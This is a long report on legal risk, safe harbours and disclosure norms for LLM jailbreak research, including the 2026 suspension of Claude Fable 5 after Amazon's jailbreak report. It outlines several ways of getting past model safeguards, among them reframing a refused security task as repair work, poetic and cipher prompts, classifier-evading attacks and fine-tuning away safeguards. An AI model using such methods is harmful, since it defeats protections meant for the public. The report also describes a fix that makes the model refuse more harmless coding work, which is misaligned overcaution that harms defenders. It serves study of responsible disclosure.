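The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The court ruled that misusing access he already had did not break this law, which covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them.

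That ruling helps a jailbreaker who has a valid account and uses the same text box as other customers. But the court didn't decide whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits or whether that requires a technical barrier. A developer might also argue that a classifier is a technical barrier and that a jailbreak bypasses it. The jailbreaker could reply that they never entered a forbidden part of the computer and only received text the developer would have preferred to block.

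A ban could weaken a researcher's legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company had broken the law by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban could therefore face a stronger claim than one who only broke the original terms.

In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also covers only people who look for security flaws, and it isn't clear that a jailbreak is one. Someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent has exposed a safety failure, but hasn't broken into a network or stolen any data.

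Copyright law is a more distant risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, which include software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, with advice from the US Copyright Office, decides which activities to exempt, and one exemption has long covered good-faith security research. In the 2024 round, researchers and security groups asked for another to cover research on bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI.

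The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption wouldn't solve them. This reasoning is mildly reassuring because it suggests that copyright law isn't the main obstacle to this kind of research. Even with an exemption, a company could still have banned the researchers' accounts.

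### Promises not to sue or ban

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues asked developers to make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

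The second commitment matters because a company can stop most research with a ban, without going to court. It is also harder to keep, since an attacker could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, decide who qualifies, or give suspended researchers a fair way to appeal. Outside vetting would prevent a company from approving only the researchers it expects to be friendly.

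Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI responded to an early draft of their paper by extending its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities, but they found that the limits of the protection remained unclear.

Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who follow its disclosure policy or its bug bounty rules. But it alone decides whether someone has acted in good faith, and neither document covers red-teaming of models. Anthropic therefore invites people to report jailbreaks without clearly promising to protect them for having found one. Neither document rules out account bans. Participants in the biology bounty are better protected, because Anthropic has authorised their testing and supplied the access, but they have to accept the secrecy terms to get that access.

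HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research on its systems as authorised, not to take legal action over that research, and to exempt it from conflicting terms of service. The company also agrees to support the researcher if someone else sues. Adopting the safe harbour would remove much of the doubt about whether jailbreaks count as security research, because the company would have specifically authorised AI testing.

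Anthropic had apparently not adopted the AI safe harbour for its main bug bounty by 7 May 2026, when that field in HackerOne's record of the programme was empty. The empty field doesn't show that Anthropic refused the standard, and the company may have adopted it since. Anthropic's older disclosure programme, now closed, had HackerOne's Gold Standard safe harbour for conventional security research, but the AI field in its HackerOne record was also empty. As for other developers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned in August 2026 that safe-harbour promises may not clearly apply to jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes.

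## How much of an attack should be published, and when?

A researcher who finds a jailbreak and hasn't signed a bounty's secrecy terms has to decide how much to publish and when. The most open choice is to publish everything immediately, including the working prompt. The researcher could also publish everything after an embargo, publish the results but keep the prompt private, tell only the developer, or, as some people do, tell nobody.

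When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it started a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Pliny the Liberator announced his jailbreak on X instead of submitting it privately. The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reports that some other people keep new jailbreaks secret so that AI companies won't try to fix them. UK AISI's testing of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse is mostly private, and OpenAI describes it as an ongoing collaboration that isn't tied to any one launch.

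| Choice | Developers | Attackers | Users and the public | Other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything at once | Learn of the flaw at the same time as attackers | Can copy the attack immediately | Learn how weak the product is | Can repeat the test |
| Publish everything after an embargo | Get time to work on a fix | Can copy whatever still works | Learn the same, but later | Can repeat the test unless the product has changed |
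| Publish results without working prompts | Get the details privately if the researcher contacts them | Get an idea of where to look | Learn how serious the flaw is | Have to trust the numbers or rebuild the attack |
| Report privately only | Get the details and face no deadline | Gain nothing | Learn nothing | Learn nothing and may repeat the work |
| Tell nobody | Don't know about the flaw | Gain nothing, unless the finder is one of them | Learn nothing | Learn nothing |

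Researchers can combine these choices. In February 2026 UK AISI published an outline of Boundary Point Jailbreaking, its automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. The institute had told the companies about the attack at least six weeks earlier, according to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026). It withheld the code, the text strings the attack produces and some details of the method.

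### The argument for publishing

Supporters of publication argue that attackers will find the same jailbreak anyway, so secrecy mainly keeps defenders from learning about it. They also argue that developers fix flaws that are made public but can ignore those reported by private email, and that science depends on results that other people can repeat.

Withholding a jailbreak helps less when attackers could easily find it themselves. FAR.AI's random search found universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 for about $58 each, so hiding one would do little to stop a competent attacker. UK AISI made a similar argument for publishing an outline of its attack, because it thought sophisticated attackers were probably already exploring the same idea. But the attack took the institute months to develop, and its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* says that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks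 to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. An attacker without that help would presumably need longer, so withholding the details probably gave defenders some time.

There are also second-hand reports of armed groups and criminals using jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. They write that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too.

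If the reports are accurate, dangerous people already want jailbreaks and can get them. This doesn't settle whether researchers should publish, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say whether a group that trains its members in jailbreaking invents its own techniques or teaches ones it found online. If the techniques came from the internet, the reports are partly evidence against publishing.

Developers tend to block prompts that have spread widely, but they do not fix every public jailbreak. One written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Many fixes have also followed private reports. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both developed defences specific to Boundary Point Jailbreaking after UK AISI shared its results with them.

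In 2025, FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about the results of its research on harmful persuasion. Newer versions of their models then made far fewer attempts to persuade people of harmful things. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that some reductions exceeded 50 percentage points and lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the improved models. Google's improvement followed a private report, but it didn't carry over to Gemini 3 Pro, even though the study was public by then.

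Publication matters more when a developer doesn't respond. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a jailbreak that uses coded text. The researchers reported it to Anthropic's user-safety email address in April 2026, wrote again on 20 May, and received no meaningful feedback. They then emailed individual Anthropic researchers at addresses found on published papers, and one answered. OpenAI's support team thanked them and passed the findings on. The researchers said they were holding back their findings to give both companies time, and the paper appeared in September. Researchers in this position can do little to hurry a company except set a publication date.

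*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack rather than a jailbreak. Side-channel attacks exploit information a system gives away while it runs, such as patterns in its encrypted traffic. The researchers notified 28 providers of language models in June 2025 and published in November. By then OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had fixed or reduced the problem, other providers had declined to act, and several had never replied. Nobody can tell how many would have acted without the prospect of publication, but publication was the only obvious way for customers of the companies that did nothing to learn about the risk.

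### What secrecy costs researchers

The argument that science needs replication is also partly right. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, published a jailbreak test in October 2026 but withheld its prompts, templates and code. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first as written and then combined with known attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%.

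However, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models might really be robust, might have failed to understand the altered requests, or might refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. They also suggest that the software that judged the answers might have made mistakes. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to read the prompts alongside the answers.

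Secrecy harms the science here because the unexplained result concerns what the benchmark is supposed to measure. MLCommons limits the harm by keeping the evidence available to authorised auditors and trusted researchers. It also withholds the attacks to prevent developers from training their models to pass the test.

### The argument for withholding

A published jailbreak can work immediately for anyone who copies it. In July 2023 researchers published a way to generate adversarial suffixes, strings of text that cause a model to answer a harmful request when added to the end of it. They had told the major developers beforehand. Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about language models, tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT that month, and it worked as described. This was a single trial, but it shows that giving notice doesn't make publication safe if the developer hasn't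 yet blocked the attack.

Keeping a finished attack prompt private removes the immediate danger that anyone could paste it in. UK AISI's method takes skill to reproduce, so it made sense for the institute to publish the idea and withhold the prompts.

Even an outline can reveal much of an attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system that turns published descriptions of jailbreaks into working attacks. The system helps safety researchers compare attacks under the same conditions, but the paper acknowledges that it may also make misuse easier. As tools like this improve, withholding code will protect people less. Some attacks require little more than the outline. The Indian Express reports that researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems with poetic language. Anyone who reads that can try it, though the best prompts probably took some work.

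Withholding also makes sense because some harm is irreversible. Nobody can recall a pathogen after releasing it, and an attacker who has saved a model's instructions keeps them after the developer fixes the jailbreak. This concern is strongest for CBRN weapons and much weaker for a jailbreak that produces insults. Public evidence of harm is limited. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that some former Boko Haram members said they were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. That is evidence of intent, but not evidence that a jailbreak has brought anyone closer to obtaining such a weapon. Even so, the possible harm is large enough that a small chance of it justifies keeping a working CBRN prompt private.

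A fix may also be partial. In May 2026, three months after UK AISI published its outline, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reported that the attack still evaded Anthropic's newest biology classifier on 92% to 100% of test requests. But the tests covered only the classifier, not the account monitoring that would make the attack harder to carry out.

As with the bounty terms, these are reasons to withhold the working prompt more than to hide the result.

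### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

Coordinated disclosure in software depends on the vendor being able to patch the flaw. The researcher waits for the patch before publishing, and customers can then read why they should install it. After that, the flaw is of little use to attackers except against people who haven't updated.

Jailbreaks often have no such patch. UK AISI describes its attack as a general method for finding jailbreaks rather than a single flaw that a developer can fix. It recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because improving a classifier that reads one exchange at a time may not be enough. The 2023 researchers doubted that developers could ever fully patch the weakness they had found. In June 2026, Willison still wondered whether Anthropic had successfully dealt with that class of attack, although he thought its newer classifiers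 were relevant.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both views can be right, since a classifier can learn to recognise a family of prompts while the model behind it remains just as likely to answer any that get through.

The lack of a clean patch makes it hard to say when an embargo should end. An embargo that lasts until there is a complete fix may never end, but a prompt published after 90 days may still work. A better rule would set a date for publishing the result and a separate condition for publishing the prompt, such as an outside retest in which the attack and its close variants fail. Some prompts would then stay private for years, but the developer couldn't use an unfinished fix as a reason to keep the whole finding secret.

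Jailbreaks also differ from software bugs in who is at risk. A software bug often puts customers at risk, and they can protect themselves by updating. When someone uses a jailbreak to plan an attack, the customer is the attacker, and the victims may never have used the product. Telling the public about the jailbreak can lead to pressure on the developer or better regulation, but it doesn't give potential victims an update they can install.

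Unlike most software companies, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can apply a fix for every user at once, so attackers can't look for customers who forgot to update. Once such a fix really works, publishing the details of the attack should be safer than it usually is in software.

The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, as the poetry attack did. If the researcher publishes once one developer has fixed it, the other developers' models are exposed. If the researcher waits for every developer, the slowest one decides when the public finds out, and some may never reply. *Whisper Leak* avoided this by notifying all 28 providers and publishing on one date. Microsoft's security team helped reach the providers. The flaw threatened users' privacy, so the researchers could accept that some providers would still be vulnerable. That would be harder to accept for a jailbreak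 that produced instructions for a nerve agent.

### Models that nobody can recall

An embargo helps even less with open-weight models. Once people have downloaded gpt-oss, OpenAI can't change their copies. It can use a private report to improve the next version, and companies that host the model can add classifiers, but anyone with an old copy can keep using the jailbreak.

A jailbreak also helps a skilled attacker less when the model is open-weight, because the attacker can remove its safeguards by training it further. FAR.AI found that combining jailbreaks with extra training was especially effective, producing harmfulness scores near 100% on DeepSeek-R1. The same approach worked on two proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. FAR.AI has also released a toolkit that measures how much more dangerous an open-weight model becomes once its safeguards are removed.

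Pliny's decision to publish his gpt-oss jailbreak was therefore easier to defend than publishing a jailbreak for a closed model would have been. Keeping it secret could not have protected many people for long. But copying a prompt takes less skill than training a model, and a prompt that works on an open model may also work on a closed one. If he had reported the jailbreak privately to OpenAI before publishing it, he would have given up little beyond being the first to announce it.

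### FAR.AI's disclosures on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections, which it called ASL-3. On the day of the release, FAR.AI's Ian McKenzie developed an attack that got past them and produced detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon. FAR.AI announced this in its newsletter *Building Bridges* (2025), saying it had since refined the method to work in other domains and was discussing fixes with Anthropic. It promised to share more after a responsible disclosure period.

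McKenzie's attack drew on *STACK*, which FAR.AI could publish in full at about the same time because the target was its own stand-in pipeline.

The autumn 2025 newsletter that reported the GPT-5 bypass also said that the model's safeguards against CBRN misuse were stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3. FAR.AI had worked with both companies to reduce the weaknesses, and OpenAI had dealt with its own before release. FAR.AI was still discussing further improvements with OpenAI, and again promised more information after a disclosure period.

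FAR.AI doesn't appear to have published a full account of either attack since then. It has described its approach only in general terms, and the newsletters leave out how many harmful requests succeeded, how long the fixes took and whether anyone outside the companies retested them.

Withholding the prompts was clearly right at first, because the Opus 4 attack worked on a product that anyone could use and produced instructions for a chemical weapon. FAR.AI may still have good reasons to withhold the technique, since a variant might work on newer models. But more than a year has passed, several times the length of a typical software embargo, and a success rate or the date of a fix would be of little use to an attacker. FAR.AI could publish that information or explain why it can't. A promise to share more "after a responsible disclosure period" would also be more useful with a date, because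 otherwise nobody can tell whether the period has ended.

FAR.AI's private report on GPT-5 allowed OpenAI to strengthen the model's safeguards before launch. If FAR.AI had held its findings until it could publish them, customers would have received the weaker safeguards. Before a release, there is also little reason to publish immediately, because nobody outside the test can use the model yet.

### Pliny and Claude Fable 5

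Pliny has usually preferred to publish quickly. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, he claimed on X that he had "liberated" it by using several AI agents to prompt it. SecurityWeek reports that he posted screenshots of its answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He also released what he said were the model's internal instructions, including those for deciding what to refuse.

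Anthropic replied that the model had kept answering after it first refused, a well-known weakness of language models, but that Pliny hadn't got past the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. The company examined his examples and said that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content.

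The answers from another model may have come from Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable 5's classifiers block a request. Some of Pliny's screenshots could therefore show the safeguard working as intended, although SecurityWeek doesn't report Anthropic saying this.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and it fits FAR.AI's later test, which found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5. But the public had only Pliny's screenshots and a summary from an Anthropic spokesperson, which weren't enough to check who was right. If Pliny had shown the full exchanges to an independent expert, that person could have said which model gave each answer and whether the content was dangerous, without publishing any of it.

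In July Pliny reportedly withheld another jailbreak because he feared it would lead to model bans. If he meant something like the US government's suspension of Fable 5 the month before, he was worried less about attackers using the prompt than about officials' reaction to it. That worry is reasonable for someone who wants people to keep access to good models, but withholding a jailbreak leaves the flaw in place unless the developer learns about it some other way. His decision also suggests that harsh reactions to published jailbreaks could discourage people from disclosing later ones.

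### Norms in academic papers

Academic researchers who study attacks have borrowed some habits from computer security. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), researchers followed the custom of describing the general method without releasing code or detailed instructions, and they told OpenAI before publishing. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) covers agents that attack software through publicly known flaws. OpenAI asked the researchers not to release their prompts to the public, and the researchers agreed to share them only on request.

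Practice is much less uniform across the field. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveys 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, a subject related to jailbreaks. Half of the papers released code or prompts. The share was 40% among peer-reviewed papers and 68% among preprints, which researchers post without formal review. The difference could come from reviewers, the kind of work that journals and conferences accept, or something else.

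The survey also looked at whether the papers helped defenders. Of the 27 that released materials, only four reported flaws to a vendor, restricted access to the materials or gave defensive advice specific to language models. Counting general security advice raises the number to 11, or 41%, compared with 26% of the papers that withheld their materials. Papers that withheld materials were therefore no more likely to help defenders. The numbers are small and may not apply to jailbreak papers, but they are a reason not to treat withholding alone as responsible disclosure.

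Recent jailbreak papers disagree even about whether to warn developers. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and kept the successful prompts private, but did not notify the companies before publication. It argues that the techniques were already well known and involved no new technical flaw. That reasoning is weak, because a developer may know about a technique without knowing that its latest model is vulnerable to it. Known techniques can still succeed in combination, as when FAR.AI used them to break Grok and Gemini. A short email to the companies before publication would have taken almost no effort.

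*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. The researchers sent technical reports to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026, and were still discussing fixes with the developers when they submitted the paper. The paper appeared in June and offers other researchers a database of attack features and prompt templates. The templates make the work easier to check, but other people may have been able to use them before the companies' fixes were ready.

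*Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) argues that releasing its method will help others build stronger defences, but acknowledges that people could misuse the examples. This is a fair argument for explaining why an attack works, but a less convincing one for publishing ready-made examples, which researchers can send to developers privately.

Many researchers now try to satisfy both sides by sharing sensitive material on request. *ADVERSA* offers full materials to researchers who want to repeat the work, and FAR.AI similarly shares its unredacted leaderboard report. This is probably the best available compromise for prompts that still work, but it lets the people who made a claim decide who may check it. They may trust someone at a famous university more readily than an unknown critic, and an individual researcher may stop answering requests after changing jobs. MLCommons is better placed to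 keep an archive of such material, since Maple and colleagues have committed it to retaining the evidence for outside review. The archive would be more useful if MLCommons published the rules for deciding who gets access.

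## What happened when a jailbreak report led the US government to suspend a model?

In June 2026 an unpublished jailbreak report led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic took the model offline for more than two weeks. Public statements and official letters establish the main dates. Most accounts of what Amazon, Anthropic and the White House told each other come from unnamed people, and these accounts conflict.

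### Before the launch

Anthropic had kept its first Mythos model, announced in April, from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected companies access through its Project Glasswing programme so they could repair their own software first. Amazon was one of the 12 launch partners, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

Fable 5 was available to everyone, so Anthropic had to rely on safeguards to prevent misuse instead of restricting access to a list of trusted partners, as it had before. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of red-teaming before launch by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams. None of them found a universal jailbreak. SecurityBrief Asia reports that participants in an external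 bug bounty also found none in more than 1,000 hours.

These results do little to rule out a narrower bypass like the one Amazon found. Anthropic had said at launch that no safeguard in the industry could stop every narrow jailbreak, and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

A source close to Anthropic said the company had told government officials several times that the release was coming and that they hadn't objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

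### From Amazon's researchers to the White House

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, and Amazon's researchers tested it that week. Katie Moussouris, the disclosure expert Anthropic asked to review their paper, has given the fullest public description of it. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. It then took them several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

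Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the paper discussed no new flaws in real software (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day, and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. This account relies on two people familiar with Amazon. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening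 and the next morning, but doesn't name the companies.

It isn't clear whether Amazon tested Fable on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). If so, Amazon was answering a request rather than choosing to bypass Anthropic. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

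### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a government licence before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export even within the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

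Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, so it shut both models off for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 pm.

The Record describes this as the first known use of export controls to pull AI software from public access. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". In his view, it relied on powers never designed for AI systems the public uses over the internet.

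### Two accounts of the same day

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his "AI czar", gave the administration's side in a post on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claims, and the table compares them with Anthropic's.

| Point in dispute | Administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | Sacks called it serious because it opened the way to a cyberweapon | The company's statement called it narrow, and said other public models could find the same minor flaws |
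| How much warning did Anthropic get? | An unnamed official said the administration spent hours early on Friday urging Anthropic to withdraw Fable | An unnamed source said the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes, with no earlier warning of a national security threat |
| What evidence did officials provide? | Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had come forward with the jailbreak | The company's statement said it had received only verbal evidence from the government |
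| How did Anthropic respond? | Sacks said chief executive Dario Amodei refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, so the government acted "reluctantly" | An unnamed source said the company explained that the technique was simple and didn't reveal a flaw in the safeguards |

Sacks gave his account under his own name and has good access to the people involved. But he said it was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it may be second-hand. Neither side disputes that Fable stayed online until the order arrived. Anthropic didn't mention a request for a fix in its statement, but it argued that the finding didn't justify a recall, which is close to what Sacks calls a refusal.

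There is better public evidence on how serious the bypass was. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tried Amazon's examples on other models. It reports that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws as Fable, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but Moussouris also expected other leading models to find the flaws.

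The comparison shows that Amazon's examples were easy. If weaker models can find every flaw in a test, the test can't show whether the technique also unlocks skills that only Mythos has. To find out, researchers would have to use the technique on flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe such a test.

Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the behaviour was a bypass at all. Defenders need to find flaws, repair them and check the repairs, and she thinks every capable model should help. Sacks worried about what attackers could do with the same help. Both have a point, because defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it.

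Her opinion carries weight because she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and helped renegotiate international export controls on hacking software. Those controls, agreed in 2013, were so broad that they also covered defenders sharing information about flaws. But Anthropic chose her to review the paper, though she says it didn't pay her, and she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. Other security professionals joined her in an open letter asking Commerce to lift the controls on the models. The others hadn't read the paper, so their letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of how serious the jailbreak was.

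### Was the jailbreak the only reason?

The order's stated reason was broader than a jailbreak. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn. The jailbreak also doesn't fully explain why the order covered Mythos 5, because that model's approved users already had the abilities that Fable's safeguards were supposed to block.

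Some officials had wanted controls before Amazon's report. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened Anthropic with controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation had access to Mythos. The White House said the organisation had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

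*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) gave another reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, a condition Anthropic could not have met by changing Fable's classifiers.

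Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied that this dispute played any part. The accounts from unnamed sources don't establish the administration's motives, but together they make it likely that Amazon's report prompted a step some officials already favoured.

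### The review and the fix

Senior Anthropic technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. Herrera and Nolan report that talks stalled the next day, but the two sides kept working, and Amazon helped review the evidence. On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable on 1 July.

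Fable came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique, and Anthropic doesn't report how many variants it tried or whether anyone outside the company measured the rate.

Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* that Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. His comment is consistent with a favourable review but doesn't confirm the wording. If CAISI did rate the old safeguards so highly, Anthropic has a stronger case that the suspension was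 out of proportion.

The fix makes Fable block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but gives no number. At launch, the company said that at least 95% of sessions ran without handing any request to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Fortune (2026). The same figure for July would show roughly how much has changed, and a figure for coding sessions alone would be much more useful.

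Moussouris had predicted that no one could stop the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the new classifier proved her right, because defenders' daily work is routine coding and debugging. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they have to use Fable with its extra refusals or switch to another model. How much this slows them down is still unknown.

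### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick's letter of 30 June attached conditions to the models' return. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to the Reuters text in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

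Anthropic published four commitments of its own:

- Government testers will get early access to models that push forward capabilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, and Anthropic staff will work beside them.
- The company will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for government tests.
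- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic already had testing agreements with the government, so some of these promises extend existing work. Sharing each new safeguard for testing would let someone outside the company check its fixes. But the promises were not entirely voluntary, because Anthropic made them while its main product was offline, or soon after, and the government can force that product offline again.

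The company also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and opened its public reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks.

### What happened to coordinated disclosure

Amazon reportedly told Anthropic promptly, which is the first step of coordinated disclosure. The second step is to allow time for a fix, but Anthropic had at most three days to respond, because Fable had been public for two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent and for three when the order arrived. *Whisper Leak* gave providers about five months. Ninety minutes is enough time to switch a model off, but far too little to train and test a classifier.

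The technique also became public in an unusual way. Anthropic, whose product had the flaw, gave the finder's paper to an outside expert, who publicly described the technique before there was a fix. This carried little risk because Fable was already offline. The expert's description gave people something to judge besides two opposing press statements, but they had to rely on one expert whom Anthropic had picked.

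Telling a government early can be right, because officials may need to warn the people whom a serious jailbreak puts at risk. The problem here was the route the report took. Bessent doesn't directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). CAISI does test models, and it could have tried Amazon's examples on Fable and on weaker models before Lutnick decided. The published accounts of those two days don't mention such a check. Taking time for a short technical review would have done little harm unless someone was already using the jailbreak in an attack, and the review would have given Anthropic a written finding to answer.

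The suspension also changed the incentives for people who find jailbreaks. Some may share Pliny's worry about model bans and keep quiet, or tell the developer but not the government. A competitor might report a jailbreak to get a rival's model suspended. Amazon competes with Anthropic but has also invested at least $13 billion in it, so it stood to lose from the suspension.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government, Nolan reports. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that nothing would have happened if Anthropic, instead of dismissing the problem, had moved to fix it or paused access. If companies believe this, they will act quickly on minor reports as well as serious ones.

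So far, Anthropic has become more open with the government and outside researchers, though under pressure. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. According to Gold, OpenAI objected to making that kind of access process the long-term default. One person familiar with the Fable order described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

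Moussouris expects other American developers to make their safeguards too sensitive so that the government doesn't single them out next. The fear is reasonable because an export ban would hurt a company far more than annoying some programmers would. Developers could show whether this is happening by publishing how often their models refused harmless coding requests before and after June.

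## How is the severity of a jailbreak graded, and who grades it?

The White House called Amazon's finding serious and Anthropic called it narrow, but neither could cite an agreed definition of either word. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft definition, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners.

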